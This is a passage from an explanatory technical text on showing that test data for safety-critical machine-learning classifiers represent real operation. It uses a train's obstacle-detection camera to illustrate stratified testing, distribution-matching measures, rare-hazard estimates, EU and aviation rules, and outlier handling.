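| German proportions | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would approve the program with a comfortable margin and the second would reject it, although both tested the same program and counted correctly. If a share *d* of the pictures show dogs, the program is right in 0.95 − 0.1*d* of cases, so it meets the promised 90% as long as dogs make up at most half of the pictures. Using a million pictures in the same proportions would only have made the testers' estimates of 94% and 86% more precise.

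Wiesbrock bases the German proportions on the numbers of dogs and cats, about three dogs to four cats. Strictly, the proportions should reflect how often people photograph each animal, and a camera in a park will record far more dogs than cats. Likewise, on the railway, the makers need to know how often the train meets a child on the track, which they cannot work out from the number of children who live near the line.

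A failure probability depends on both the classifier and its operational profile. Training determines which inputs the train's classifier gets wrong, but the line, the timetable and the weather determine how often those inputs occur, so a certificate that omits these conditions is incomplete.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the same holds for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Two people who use the same model can meet failures at different rates because they ask for different things, and they may also disagree about what counts as a failure. The important factor is how often users run into a fault. Zhao supports this with an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would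 prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

Scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, do not reflect how often a particular user sets each kind of task. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) weight a model's results by that frequency, so a Python programmer and a lawyer get different figures for the same model. Their method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, but in a long conversation one error can lead to the next.

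### Hazards too rare for a proportional sample

On a line where one picture in 20,000 shows a person, a proportional sample of 30,000 pictures contains 1.5 such pictures on average and has a 22% chance of containing none. The sample would closely match the proportions on the line but would be a poor test of whether the classifier can detect people. Medicine has the same problem. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) mentions a claim that an app detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never reported it could be about as accurate.

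The train's makers can collect hazards on purpose, for instance by placing dummies on a closed track. Their data then contain enough people, but they are no longer a miniature of real operation, and the raw error rate no longer estimates the failure probability. These two aims conflict only if the sample itself has to be representative. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed to speak of a representative *method* instead. As Chasalow and Levy explain, a sample may be disproportionate if one knows each unit's chance of selection, because the result can then be corrected with weights based on those chances.

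In practice, the engineers divide operation into strata, which are groups of cases that do not overlap and together make up the whole. Let stratum *i* account for a share *w*ᵢ of operation. If the classifier makes *e*ᵢ dangerous errors in *n*ᵢ test cases drawn at random from that stratum, the estimate is

*p̂* = *w*₁*e*₁/*n*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂/*n*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*e*ₘ/*n*ₘ.

Suppose the classifier must miss no more than 1% of encounters with a person on the track. The person is upright in 98% of these encounters and lying down in 2%. The makers test 1,000 independent encounters and deliberately include many in which the person is lying down.

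| Stratum | Share in operation | Tests | Missed | Miss rate | Upper limit, 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 98% | 600 | 0 | 0% | 0.61% |
| Lying down | 2% | 400 | 40 | 10% | 13.4% |

The raw miss rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%, which is too high for the classifier to meet its target. The weighted estimate is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 10% = 0.2%. To get an upper limit, the makers weight the two limits in the last column. Each is wrong with a probability of at most 2.5%, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. The overall miss rate is then at most 0.98 × 0.61% + 0.02 × 13.4% ≈ 0.87%, which meets the target.

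Most of that 0.87% comes from upright people, even though the classifier missed none of them. If the makers devote too many of their tests to the rare hazard, they become less certain about the common case. A proportional test would have contained 980 upright people and 20 lying down. With two misses among the 20, the overall limit would have been somewhat lower, at 0.63%. But the limit for people lying down would have been 32%, so nobody could have told whether the classifier recognises them reasonably well or hardly at all.

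The method depends on knowing the shares. If 5% of the people are in fact lying down, the same test results give a limit of 1.25%, and the claim fails. Such shares are hard to determine because rare hazards seldom appear in the operator's records or the test data. A cautious assessor will use the highest plausible share for the stratum in which the classifier does worst.

Every stratum also needs enough cases. Where there are none, the only safe limit on the miss rate is 100%, so an untested stratum that makes up 1% of encounters uses up the whole target by itself. No weight can replace missing cases, which is why completeness has to come first. (The total variation bound charges for an untested situation in the same way.)

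Finally, the cases within each stratum must resemble those encountered in operation. Four hundred pictures of one dummy in one position would not meet this condition. Wiesbrock would keep subdividing until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each stratum, but admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources. He adds that any approximation to the true population is better than none. An approximation may be good enough for comparing two products, but a safety claim requires knowing in which direction the approximation errs.

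Dividing data into finer strata soon leaves too little data in each. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard obtained 54 strata from three properties (age, sex and race), and ten yes-or-no properties of a railway scene would give 1,024. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that developers who lack the necessary data often preserve the share of each property but not of each combination, and may then overlook errors in a group such as black women. The missing rainy nights are an example of the same problem.

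Weights can also make an existing test set usable for the intended profile. Engineers label each old test case with its stratum and recalculate the result, which is usually cheaper than collecting new pictures. Wiesbrock warns that this changes the statistical significance of the result, so 3/*n* no longer applies with *n* as the total number of pictures. Zhao describes the same correction for tests that seek out likely failures, so engineers can use a single campaign both to find faults and to estimate how often they will matter.

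An acceptable average can hide an unacceptable result for one group. The classifier in the example meets its target while it overlooks one in ten people who are lying on the rails. In Wiesbrock's constructed case, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with dark skin at twice this limit and people with light skin at one hundredth of it, so with equal numbers of both, the average is about the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately. Each group then needs its own full test, which at this limit means some 300 million cases without an error.

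### Whether training data must be representative too

In their 2022 list, Braband and Schäbe require both training data and validation data to be representative. Wiesbrock agrees and holds that the requirements for the two are the same. Training data needs to be representative because training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error over the training pictures. If most of these were taken on sunny afternoons, errors at night hardly affect that average. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a 2011 study of image data sets in which Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros found that adding training data unlike the test data made a classifier less effective.

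Rare hazards are the main argument against making training data proportional. A proportional training set of a million pictures from the line would contain about 50 people, too few to affect the average error noticeably. For the classifier to learn to recognize people, developers have to show it far more of them than a proportional set would contain. Kaindl and Kramer's procedure adds rare and borderline cases for the same purpose.

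Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the two approaches on US census data. They predicted people's incomes from age, education, working hours and similar details, and drew two kinds of training sample, each of about 31,000 people, from about 157,000 Californians. The miniature had the right proportions of age, sex and race, while the coverage sample favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics. The model trained on the miniature did better on other Californians, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83, and was practically as good as a model trained on all 157,000. Across the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model did better in 41 of the 50, and its error was 4% lower on average. Its predictions also differed less between white and Native American people.

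The experiment used a linear model, which probably makes the choice of training data matter more than it would for a large neural network. A straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, so the fit favours the regions with the most points. A flexible model can learn the right answer for common and rare inputs alike if it has enough examples of each kind. But a proportional sample does not provide that coverage for rare hazards.

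The two requirements also differ in the consequences of violating them. The zero-failure bound applies to a finished, frozen classifier, and its derivation assumes nothing about how the classifier was produced. Unrepresentative training data may produce a bad classifier, but a representative test will expose it. If the test data has the wrong proportions, however, the claim is unreliable, and this cannot be detected from the result. It is therefore reasonable to ask for coverage in training, with extra weight on dangerous cases, and to require operational proportions, or known weights, only for the test.

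One exception is a claim that rests on the training data themselves. In Braband and Schäbe's toy system for sorting objects into "left" and "right", the same examples are used to set the threshold and to bound the error probabilities, with no separate test. Those examples must be drawn at random from each class as it occurs in operation. A test also cannot expose a gap that its data share with the training data, such as a lack of examples with snow. Shared gaps easily arise when developers split one pool of data into training and test sets.

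### "Sufficiently representative" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires representative data for high-risk systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and testing data must be relevant to the system's intended purpose, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as developers can make them. The data must also have "the appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, with regard to the groups of people on whom the system will be used. They must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use.

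The article does not specify which sense of "representative" applies. It lists completeness separately, so coverage alone is unlikely to be enough. Its reference to statistical properties and the setting of use suggests a miniature, with the same proportions as the population. But the same sentence also covers training data, and a strict miniature would be a strange requirement there. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, says the rule is meant to ensure that the system performs as intended and safely, and that it does not become a source of unlawful discrimination. Safe performance on average requires the right proportions, while protecting small groups requires enough cases of each.

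On the most workable reading, which follows Neyman, data are sufficiently representative if they support a justified conclusion about the intended use. The article allows this reading, because a combination of data sets may have the required characteristics even if no single one does. A proportional sample from the line and a collection of staged hazards could together meet the requirement, provided the makers know the weights. The word "sufficiently" sets no numerical threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that much still depends on how practitioners choose and divide their test data, and they want providers to document these choices.

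The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026 because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. DLA Piper gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, many of which would otherwise have come under the rules on 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, including safety components, the date is 2 August 2028.

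Even then, Article 10 will probably not apply directly to the train's camera. The Act's requirements apply alongside the product laws in Section A of Annex I, but the rail interoperability rules are in Section B, where the Act largely leaves the requirements to sector legislation. For the railway, the statistical reason to use representative test data is still stronger than the legal one.

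## Checking whether data match the operating environment

To check whether test pictures are representative, an assessor has to compare them with a description of future operation, because future operation cannot be observed yet. The description lists the conditions on the line and the share of each. The statistics are fairly simple; writing a correct and complete description is harder.

### What the aviation regulator asks for

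Aviation has unusually detailed guidance on checking whether data match the operating environment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out what it expects from makers of learned systems in its concept paper on machine learning. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, engineers at the German Aerospace Center, pick out the items that concern this match.

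| EASA item | What the makers have to do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Write down quality requirements for training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and a traceable origin |
| DM-07-2 | Show that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs, for instance with a goodness-of-fit test |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) with the necessary completeness and representativeness |
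| LM-16 | Cover the parameters of the ODD in pairs |

EASA uses "representative" to mean that data have the right proportions. It sets no numerical threshold for this or for completeness, so makers must propose and defend their own.

This guidance is still changing. EASA published the second issue of the concept paper in March 2024 and proposed a third in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and systems that run with little or no human intervention. EASA took comments on it until 12 August. The agency is also preparing binding rules. In September 2026, AVweb reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first draft of those rules had closed in March and that EASA had not yet answered them.

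### Comparing one parameter at a time

The procedure starts with a list of the ODD's parameters. For the train, these might be the time of day, rainfall, visibility, track curvature, and the type and distance of any obstacle. Each parameter then needs a target distribution, meaning how often each value should occur. Stefani and colleagues recommend taking it from records of real operation. If there are none, the makers turn to a trusted simulation, then to a physical argument for a particular distribution, and finally to experts or existing standards. If none of these provides a target, the parameter stays marked as undefined. The makers record the source of every target so that an assessor can challenge it.

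To compare the data with a target, engineers cut the parameter's range into *k* bins. Let *p*ᵢ be the target share of bin *i*, and *q*ᵢ its share among the *n* test cases. The traditional tool is the chi-squared test, which EASA names as one option. It uses the statistic

χ² = *n* × [(*q*₁ − *p*₁)²/*p*₁ + … + (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)²/*p*ₖ].

If the data come from the target distribution, χ² averages *k* − 1. A much larger value is evidence that they do not.

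The factor *n* makes the test awkward for this purpose. Suppose 40% of the train's decisions should fall at night. With 100 test pictures, of which 48 show night, χ² is 2.7, below the usual limit of 3.84 for two bins, and the data pass. With 1.97 million pictures, of which 40.2% show night, χ² is about 33 and the data fail, although they are far closer to the target. The test detects whether there is any difference at all, and with enough data it nearly always finds one, but a safety engineer needs to know how large the difference is.

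Two other measures describe its size. Cramér's *V* removes the sample size from the same statistic:

*V* = √(χ²/*n*).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the shares by their ratio:

*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + … + *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ).

Both are zero if the shares agree exactly. *D* rises sharply when the data have hardly any cases in a bin where the target has some, and it becomes infinite if such a bin is empty. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving every empty bin a share of one in a million. For the 1.97 million pictures above, *V* is 0.004 and *D* about 0.00001, so the match is nearly perfect by both measures.

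### A trial on collision avoidance

Stefani and colleagues tried the measures on two neural networks that help an aircraft avoid another by turning or by climbing and descending. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data came from earlier experiments and were not designed to be representative. They divided most parameters into 100 bins and took the targets from expert judgement.

The chi-squared test rejected the expected distribution even for the time left until the closest approach, where the data were almost exactly uniform, as the experts expected. The rows are also snapshots from continuous flights, so they depend on one another, and the test result would be doubtful even for a smaller sample. The team dropped the test as a criterion and kept the other two measures. The table shows five of the eight parameters. The values in its last column are calculated with the formula for *V* given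 above.

| Parameter | Target | Bins filled | *D* | *V* as reported | *V* by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.013 |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 90% | 1.04 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64% | 1.55 | 0.24 | 2.3 |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | Uniform | 99% | 1.12 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95% | 1.16 | 0.56 | 5.5 |

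The relative altitude data spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled 90% of the bins, so a check of coverage alone would have raised little concern. But most of the values lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread them over 2,800 feet in either direction. The study graded the divergence of 1.04 a "fail", a grade that starts at 0.5, but graded the Cramér's *V* of 0.17 "good".

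The disagreement between the two measures is probably an artefact of how *V* was calculated. Stefani and colleagues print the same formula for *V* as above, but their reported values do not fit it. For the time to closest approach, a *V* of 0.0013 with at most 1.97 million rows would mean a χ² of about 3 or less. With 100 bins, chance alone produces a χ² of about 99, so the test could not have rejected that match. Their discussion mentions also dividing by the degrees of freedom, here 99, which makes *V* about ten times smaller. But the grades come from a convention for *V* without that division. Without it, relative altitude has a *V* of 1.7, far above the 0.4 at which "fail" begins, and the two measures agree.

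A failed check may also mean that the target distribution is unrealistic. The team concedes that real encounters cluster at small differences in altitude, so the simulation may have been more realistic than the experts' broad curve. The excellent match for the time to closest approach is weak evidence that the data are representative, because any simulation that records two approaching aircraft at regular intervals produces a nearly uniform distribution. The trial shows that the procedure can be carried out, but deciding whether the data suit the two networks would require targets from real air traffic.

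Stefani and colleagues describe their grades as heuristic. They call a match "excellent" if *D* is below 0.05 or *V* below 0.10, and they require at least one case in every bin. Those limits are much too loose for the train. Suppose snow covers the lens in 0.5% of decisions, the classifier fails in 20% of those decisions, and one of 30,000 test pictures shows the condition. No bin is empty, *D* is 0.02 and *V* is 0.07, so the match is excellent by both measures. Yet the snow alone adds 0.001 to the failure probability, ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000. A usable threshold has to be based on the claim and on how much a wrong share could add to the failure probability, which depends on how badly the classifier does in that condition. Stefani and colleagues plan stricter limits for parameters that matter more for safety, which they consider necessary before the method can support certification.

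### Why separate matches are not enough

Stefani and colleagues compare each parameter with its own target but do not compare the joint distribution. This can miss gaps such as the lack of rainy nights in the earlier test set. That set has exactly the right shares of rain (30%) and night (40%), so *D* and *V* are zero for each parameter on its own. But rainy nights should make up 10% of the set. When *D* and *V* are calculated over the four combinations of weather and time of day, using the same small share for the empty combination, they are 1.10 and 0.46, which are both fails.

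The two separate shares are compatible with any share of rainy nights from 0 to 30%. With the failure rates assumed earlier (1 in 2,000 on rainy nights and 1 in 20,000 otherwise), the overall failure probability could then be anything from 0.00005 to 0.000185. Multiplying the shares, which would be correct only if rain and darkness were independent, gives 12% rainy nights and a failure probability of 0.000104. This is just above the claimed limit, while the true value of 0.000095 is just below it.

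EASA's pairwise requirement would reveal this gap, since rain and night are a pair. But it can miss combinations of three or more properties. A test set could contain rainy nights, people lying down in the rain and people lying down at night, and still have nobody lying on the track on a rainy night. Ten yes-or-no properties of a scene have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen scenes are enough to include every pair of values. A pair also counts as covered even if it occurs in only one picture.

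Stefani and colleagues check proportions before combinations, because adding data to correct the proportions also changes the mix of combinations. However, adding pictures to fill a missing combination can also distort proportions that were correct. Whichever check comes first, the same final data set has to pass both, either as it is or with known weights for the cases added on purpose.

### A probability for every combination

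Wiesbrock models the joint distribution itself. He starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in the ODD, their properties and how they relate. In his railway example, a line has a type and consists of curved pieces with a length and a radius, and a signal has a state and a position beside the track. He divides each property into classes, so every possible scene falls into exactly one combination. A "probabilistically extended ontology" adds the probability of each combination.

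There are too many of these probabilities to enter by hand, so Wiesbrock asks instead for the frequency of each property on its own and a description of how the properties depend on one another. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that fits both. Weather services and statistical offices can often supply the frequencies.

Some dependencies are logical, such as the rule that snow never falls in warm weather. If it is cold 30% of the time and snows 5% of the time, treating the two as independent would put snow in warm weather at 3.5%. Under the rule, all the snow falls in cold weather, so it is cold with snow 5% of the time, cold without snow 25% and warm 70%. If the inputs were 5% cold and 10% snow, no joint distribution could satisfy the rule, so the method can also expose statistics that contradict each other.

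Other dependencies are looser, such as how temperature rises and falls over the day. The modeller draws a curve of temperature against time, and the algorithm searches for the joint distribution that puts the probability as close to the curve as possible without changing how often each time and each temperature occurs. This is an optimal transport problem. Because real temperatures do not follow a curve exactly, a noise setting spreads the probability out. At full noise, time and temperature are independent.

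The noise setting can affect safety. If a modeller links rain to night in the running example, the share of rainy nights is 30% without noise and 12% at full noise, and the failure probability falls from 0.000185 to 0.000104. The separate frequencies of rain and night are correct in both cases. Wiesbrock suggests checking the assumed dependencies against measured correlations. An assessor should insist on this check for combinations in which the classifier is weak. Wiesbrock also reports that in his experiments even rough probability models gave clearly better test results than systematically choosing combinations without regard to frequency.

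Once the model exists, a program can draw test cases from it in the right proportions. Each draw gives a description such as "regional line, sharp curve, heavy rain, person at medium distance", and engineers need a real or simulated picture to match. They may need a great many, because even a classifier whose true failure probability is half the limit of 1 in 10,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a longer test that tolerates some errors. With about 315,000 cases, this test has a 5% risk of rejecting such a classifier and a 5% risk of accepting one whose failure probability is exactly at the limit.

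### Collecting every kind of obstacle

For rare obstacles, the frequencies that such a model needs may be unknown. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) instead ask how many pictures one has to sample before every kind of obstacle has appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after a collector who buys packets until the set of coupons is complete.

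Let there be *m* kinds, and let each draw produce kind *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. The expected number of draws until all have appeared is

*E* = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−*p*₁*x*)) × … × (1 − e^(−*p*ₘ*x*))] d*x*.

If twenty kinds are equally common, seeing them all takes 72 draws on average, and 117 draws are enough in 95% of cases. But if one kind makes up 1 in 1,000 draws, the collector needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it, however common the others are. This follows from rearranging the rule of three, which gives about 3/*p* draws for a kind with probability *p*.

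Gleirscher and colleagues use the network itself to sort pictures of obstacles into classes. Two pictures belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other while the network's output stays at "obstacle". The engineers draw random pictures of obstacles from a large database until they have found at least one from every class. If many pictures fit no class, the network has missed obstacles, so the engineers retrain it and start again.

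The proposal also includes a test for overlooked classes. The engineers suppose that one exists with probability *p*ᵤ, scale down the other probabilities so that the total stays 1, and calculate how many further runs would almost certainly reveal it. If it does not appear in those runs, they conclude that the list of classes is complete.

The conclusion holds only for overlooked classes with a probability of at least *p*ᵤ, the value Gleirscher and colleagues assumed. They turned to the coupon argument because estimating very small error probabilities directly takes enormous samples, but their last step has the same problem. Ruling out a missed class with a probability of 1 in a million takes about 3 million draws, as many as a direct test would need if it found no errors. The argument does provide a stopping rule for coverage and a way to notice early that a test is too short for the rarest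 obstacle on the list. It also depends on the database, because if no picture in it shows a fallen catenary wire, no number of draws will produce one.

### Estimating what has not yet appeared

One can estimate how much is missing without assuming a probability for it. The method goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Take *n* independent cases from operation, sort them into kinds, and let *N*₁ be the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next case belongs to a kind not yet seen is

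*N*₁/*n*.

If we remove one case from the sample, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when it was the only case of that kind. The share of such cases therefore estimates how often a new case would be of a kind not found in a sample one case smaller. For the full sample, this estimate is on average slightly too high, by at most 1/*n*.

Suppose the operator has logged 2,000 independent encounters with obstacles, and six kinds of obstacle, including a sofa and a hot-air balloon, appear once each. The estimate is that 6/2,000, or about 0.3%, of future encounters will involve a kind of obstacle not in the log. If the makers cannot say how the classifier treats such obstacles, they should assume that it misses them. These misses would then make up almost a third of the 1% that the earlier target allows.

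The true probability can be higher than such an estimate. The formula gives zero whenever no kind occurs exactly once, even if the list is incomplete. An upper limit requires a second sample, so the makers fix the list after the first 2,000 encounters and then collect fresh ones. If *n* of these contain nothing new, the unseen kinds together have a probability of at most 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1 in 10,000, the operator would have to log another 30,000 encounters with no new kind, and few lines have that many in a decade.

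The estimate also depends on how finely the encounters are sorted into kinds. It is 100% if every picture counts as its own kind, because each kind then occurs once, and zero if "obstacle" is the only kind. The encounters must be sorted by differences that affect the classifier, the same standard Wiesbrock sets for dividing up the ODD. They must also come from ordinary operation, because a log of staged tests with dummies provides no information about objects such as sofas.

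### Parameters nobody listed

All of these methods begin with a list of parameters or categories, so they cannot reveal missing data for a condition that nobody listed. If nobody has thought of low sun on wet rails, for example, the results will not show an empty bin or a missing pair for it. The satellite signal in the earlier jamming case was such an unlisted input.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observe that descriptions written by experts are often incomplete, especially about how parameters influence each other. They build the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition *i* gets a bell-shaped function *a*ᵢ, which is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition *x* belongs to the ODD to the degree

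*a*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *a*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *a*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ(*x*)),

and counts as inside if this exceeds a threshold. Two recorded conditions with values of 0.6 and 0.5 at *x* together give 0.8. Where engineers know that a condition lies outside, the algorithm shrinks the nearby bells until it does.

Drawing the boundary from recorded data can reproduce an irregular shape that no expert would have written down, such as high speeds occurring only on straight track. It does not supply missing parameters, because each record contains only the quantities that were measured. Christensen and colleagues also ignore how often a condition occurred when they draw the boundary, so the result describes what may happen and cannot replace the operational profile.

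Engineers can look for differences that nobody has listed by mixing equal numbers of test pictures and pictures from the line, then training a second classifier to tell them apart. If it classifies a fraction *a* of new pictures from this mix correctly, the total variation distance between the two sources is at least 2*a* − 1, apart from sampling error. At 70% accuracy the distance is at least 0.4, so the test pictures clearly differ from those on the line, even if every listed parameter matches. The difference may be harmless, such as a new image format, so somebody has to find out what the second classifier relied on. Accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence of a match, because a better classifier might have found a difference. Comparing pictures also does not check whether the labels mean the same thing in both sets.

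### Moving to another place or another camera

Some classic examples of the effects of unlisted differences come from medicine. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above one without was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Another network could tell almost without error which of the two systems an X-ray came from. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% from the other, so a network could score well by recognising the hospital system, which would not help it elsewhere.

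WILDS, a collection of such tests that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, includes a task of recognising tumours in images of lymph node tissue. A network trained on images from three hospitals classified 93% of new images from those hospitals correctly, but only 70% of images from another hospital. Networks have changed a lot since then, so these figures don't indicate how large the drop would be today. Testing on data from a separate hospital is still the right design, because a random split of the pooled data would have shown only the higher figure. The makers of the train's classifier can do the same by keeping all data from some lines or cameras out of training and testing on it separately.

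Gleirscher and colleagues point out that findings about obstacle detection in cars do not transfer directly to railways, because trains need to detect obstacles at different distances and determine whether an object is on their own track.

The tests the makers have to repeat after a move depend on what has changed. If the new line has more rain, they can reweight their old test results, provided the classifier does as well in each condition as before. A new camera can change the failure rates themselves. Suppose each condition is as common as before, but the new sensor is noisier in poor light and the failure rate on rainy nights doubles to 1 in 1,000. The overall failure probability then rises from 0.000095 to 0.000145 and breaks the claim, even though the data still match the operating environment perfectly on weather, time of day and obstacles. Reweighting the old results cannot reveal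 this, so the makers need fresh pictures from the new camera in every condition that matters.

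## What counts as an outlier and which rules are set in advance

Even a test set with the right proportions will contain pictures that do not seem to belong, such as a half-black frame or an unexpected scene. Engineers tend to call all of these outliers, but whether deleting them does harm depends on how each picture came about.

### Five things called outliers

An outlier is a value far from the pattern of the rest of the data, and how far is a matter of convention. A common rule, from the statistician John Tukey, takes the range that holds the middle half of the data and flags every value more than one and a half times that range's width beyond either end. Even if the data follow a bell curve and contain no errors, the rule flags about 0.7% of them. In 1980, the statistician Douglas Hawkins defined an outlier by its cause, as an observation that differs so much from the others that one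 suspects a different mechanism produced it. Unlike Tukey's rule, which a program can apply, this definition requires someone to investigate how the value was produced.

For the train's camera, at least five different things go by the name.

| What it is | Example |
|---|---|
| Recording fault | The recorder loses part of a file, and the lower half of the picture is black |
| Wrong label | A worker in grey stands between the rails, and the label is "track clear" |
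| Rare valid case inside the operational design domain (ODD) | Somebody carries a mattress across the track |
| Input outside the ODD | The train stands in the washing hall, where the classifier has no task |
| Inlier | The recorder stores an old picture of the empty track again, with a new time stamp |

An inlier is a data point that is faulty or doesn't belong in the data set but looks normal. For example, if a recorder repeats an earlier picture of an empty track while a person is on it, that hazard is missing from the test data, and nobody can tell from the picture.

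Other pictures look abnormal, but their cause is unclear. If a picture is entirely white, low sun may have overexposed it, which is rare but inside the ODD. The camera's exposure control may have failed, which can also happen in service. Or the recorder may have damaged the file after the camera delivered a good picture, a fault that would not occur in service. The pixels are the same in all three cases, so the engineers need the equipment's logs or a second camera to tell them apart.

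Aviation engineers have sorted such cases by their relation to the operational design domain (ODD). Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, give the example of a learned take-off function whose ODD covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

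| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.2 at 2,000 feet |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter is at its limit | Mach 0 at sea level |
| Corner case | Several parameters are at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level; Mach 0 at 15,000 feet is infeasible, because no runway is that high |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.5 at sea level |
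| Inlier | An error has moved the data into the ODD | An altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because its description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in warmer air than the training data covered |

Kaakai and colleagues group outliers, inliers and novelties as anomalies and require developers to keep them out of the training data, because the function is not meant to handle them. But the function must give correct answers for edge cases and feasible corner cases. They also want engineers to study outliers found in service, since these may show that the ODD is too narrow. For example, heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off.

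The word "outlier" has two meanings that can conflict. A statistician would call the person with the mattress an outlier, but an aviation engineer would count this case as valid data inside the operational design domain (ODD). A developer who reads the aviation rule in the statistical sense would delete the rare hazards that the classifier most needs to learn.

### How one point moves a boundary

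A stray point can shift the boundary between two classes much as it tilted the line in Anscombe's third data set. Take the toy system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured value, and let it place its threshold midway between the averages of the two classes. It learns from ten examples of each:

left: −1.4, −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4
right: 2.6, 3.1, 3.4, 3.7, 3.9, 4.1, 4.3, 4.6, 4.9, 5.4

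The class averages are 0 and 4, so the threshold halfway between them is 2, and all twenty examples are on the correct side. If somebody enters 4.1 as 41, the average of the right-hand class rises to 7.69 and the threshold to about 3.85, which puts four of that class's ten examples on the wrong side.

Extreme values are worth checking because large errors tend to end up among them. In a benchmark for data mined from scientific literature, *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports that when 15% of the records were wrong, errors made up 89% of the twenty largest values, but about two of the twenty were genuine.

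The doubtful point near the boundary that Braband and Schäbe describe is harder to judge than an extreme value, because an error there can spread to everything nearby. According to Sapir (2025), in *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples*, this is because common learning methods all assume that similar inputs have similar answers. One of them, the linear support vector machine, gives each training point a "slack" that is zero if the point is safely on the correct side and grows as the point moves to the wrong one. Training keeps the average slack low while also penalising steep functions. One hard-to-fit point among thousands hardly changes the average, so training may leave it on the wrong side.

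Suppose the point in question is a picture labelled as a person half hidden by a signal post, which the classifier sorts as "track clear". If the label is right and 2% of encounters with people look like this, the classifier may miss 2% of people, twice the share the earlier target allowed. If the label is wrong and the shape is a bush, the classifier was right. The engineers cannot tell which is true from this picture alone, so they have to collect more pictures of similar scenes and check which answer is correct there.

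Braband and Schäbe conclude that developers must either classify all training data correctly or be able to calculate the error probability well. The second option is safer because a flexible model can reach a perfect training score by also learning the wrong labels.

### Robust estimation and its price

Robust estimation limits the influence of any single point. The simplest robust estimate is the median, the middle value. When 4.1 becomes 41, the median of the right class moves only from 4.0 to 4.1, and a threshold midway between the two class medians moves from 2.0 to 2.05.

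For larger models, developers change the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. If *r* is the error on one example, the Huber loss is

*r*²/2 if |*r*| ≤ δ, and δ|*r*| − δ²/2 if |*r*| > δ.

With the Huber loss, an example's influence on the parameters grows with its error up to a threshold δ and then stays constant. With a truncated loss, examples beyond the threshold have no influence. *Step-E* (2025) points out that developers have to set such thresholds by hand and have little control over how many examples they discard.

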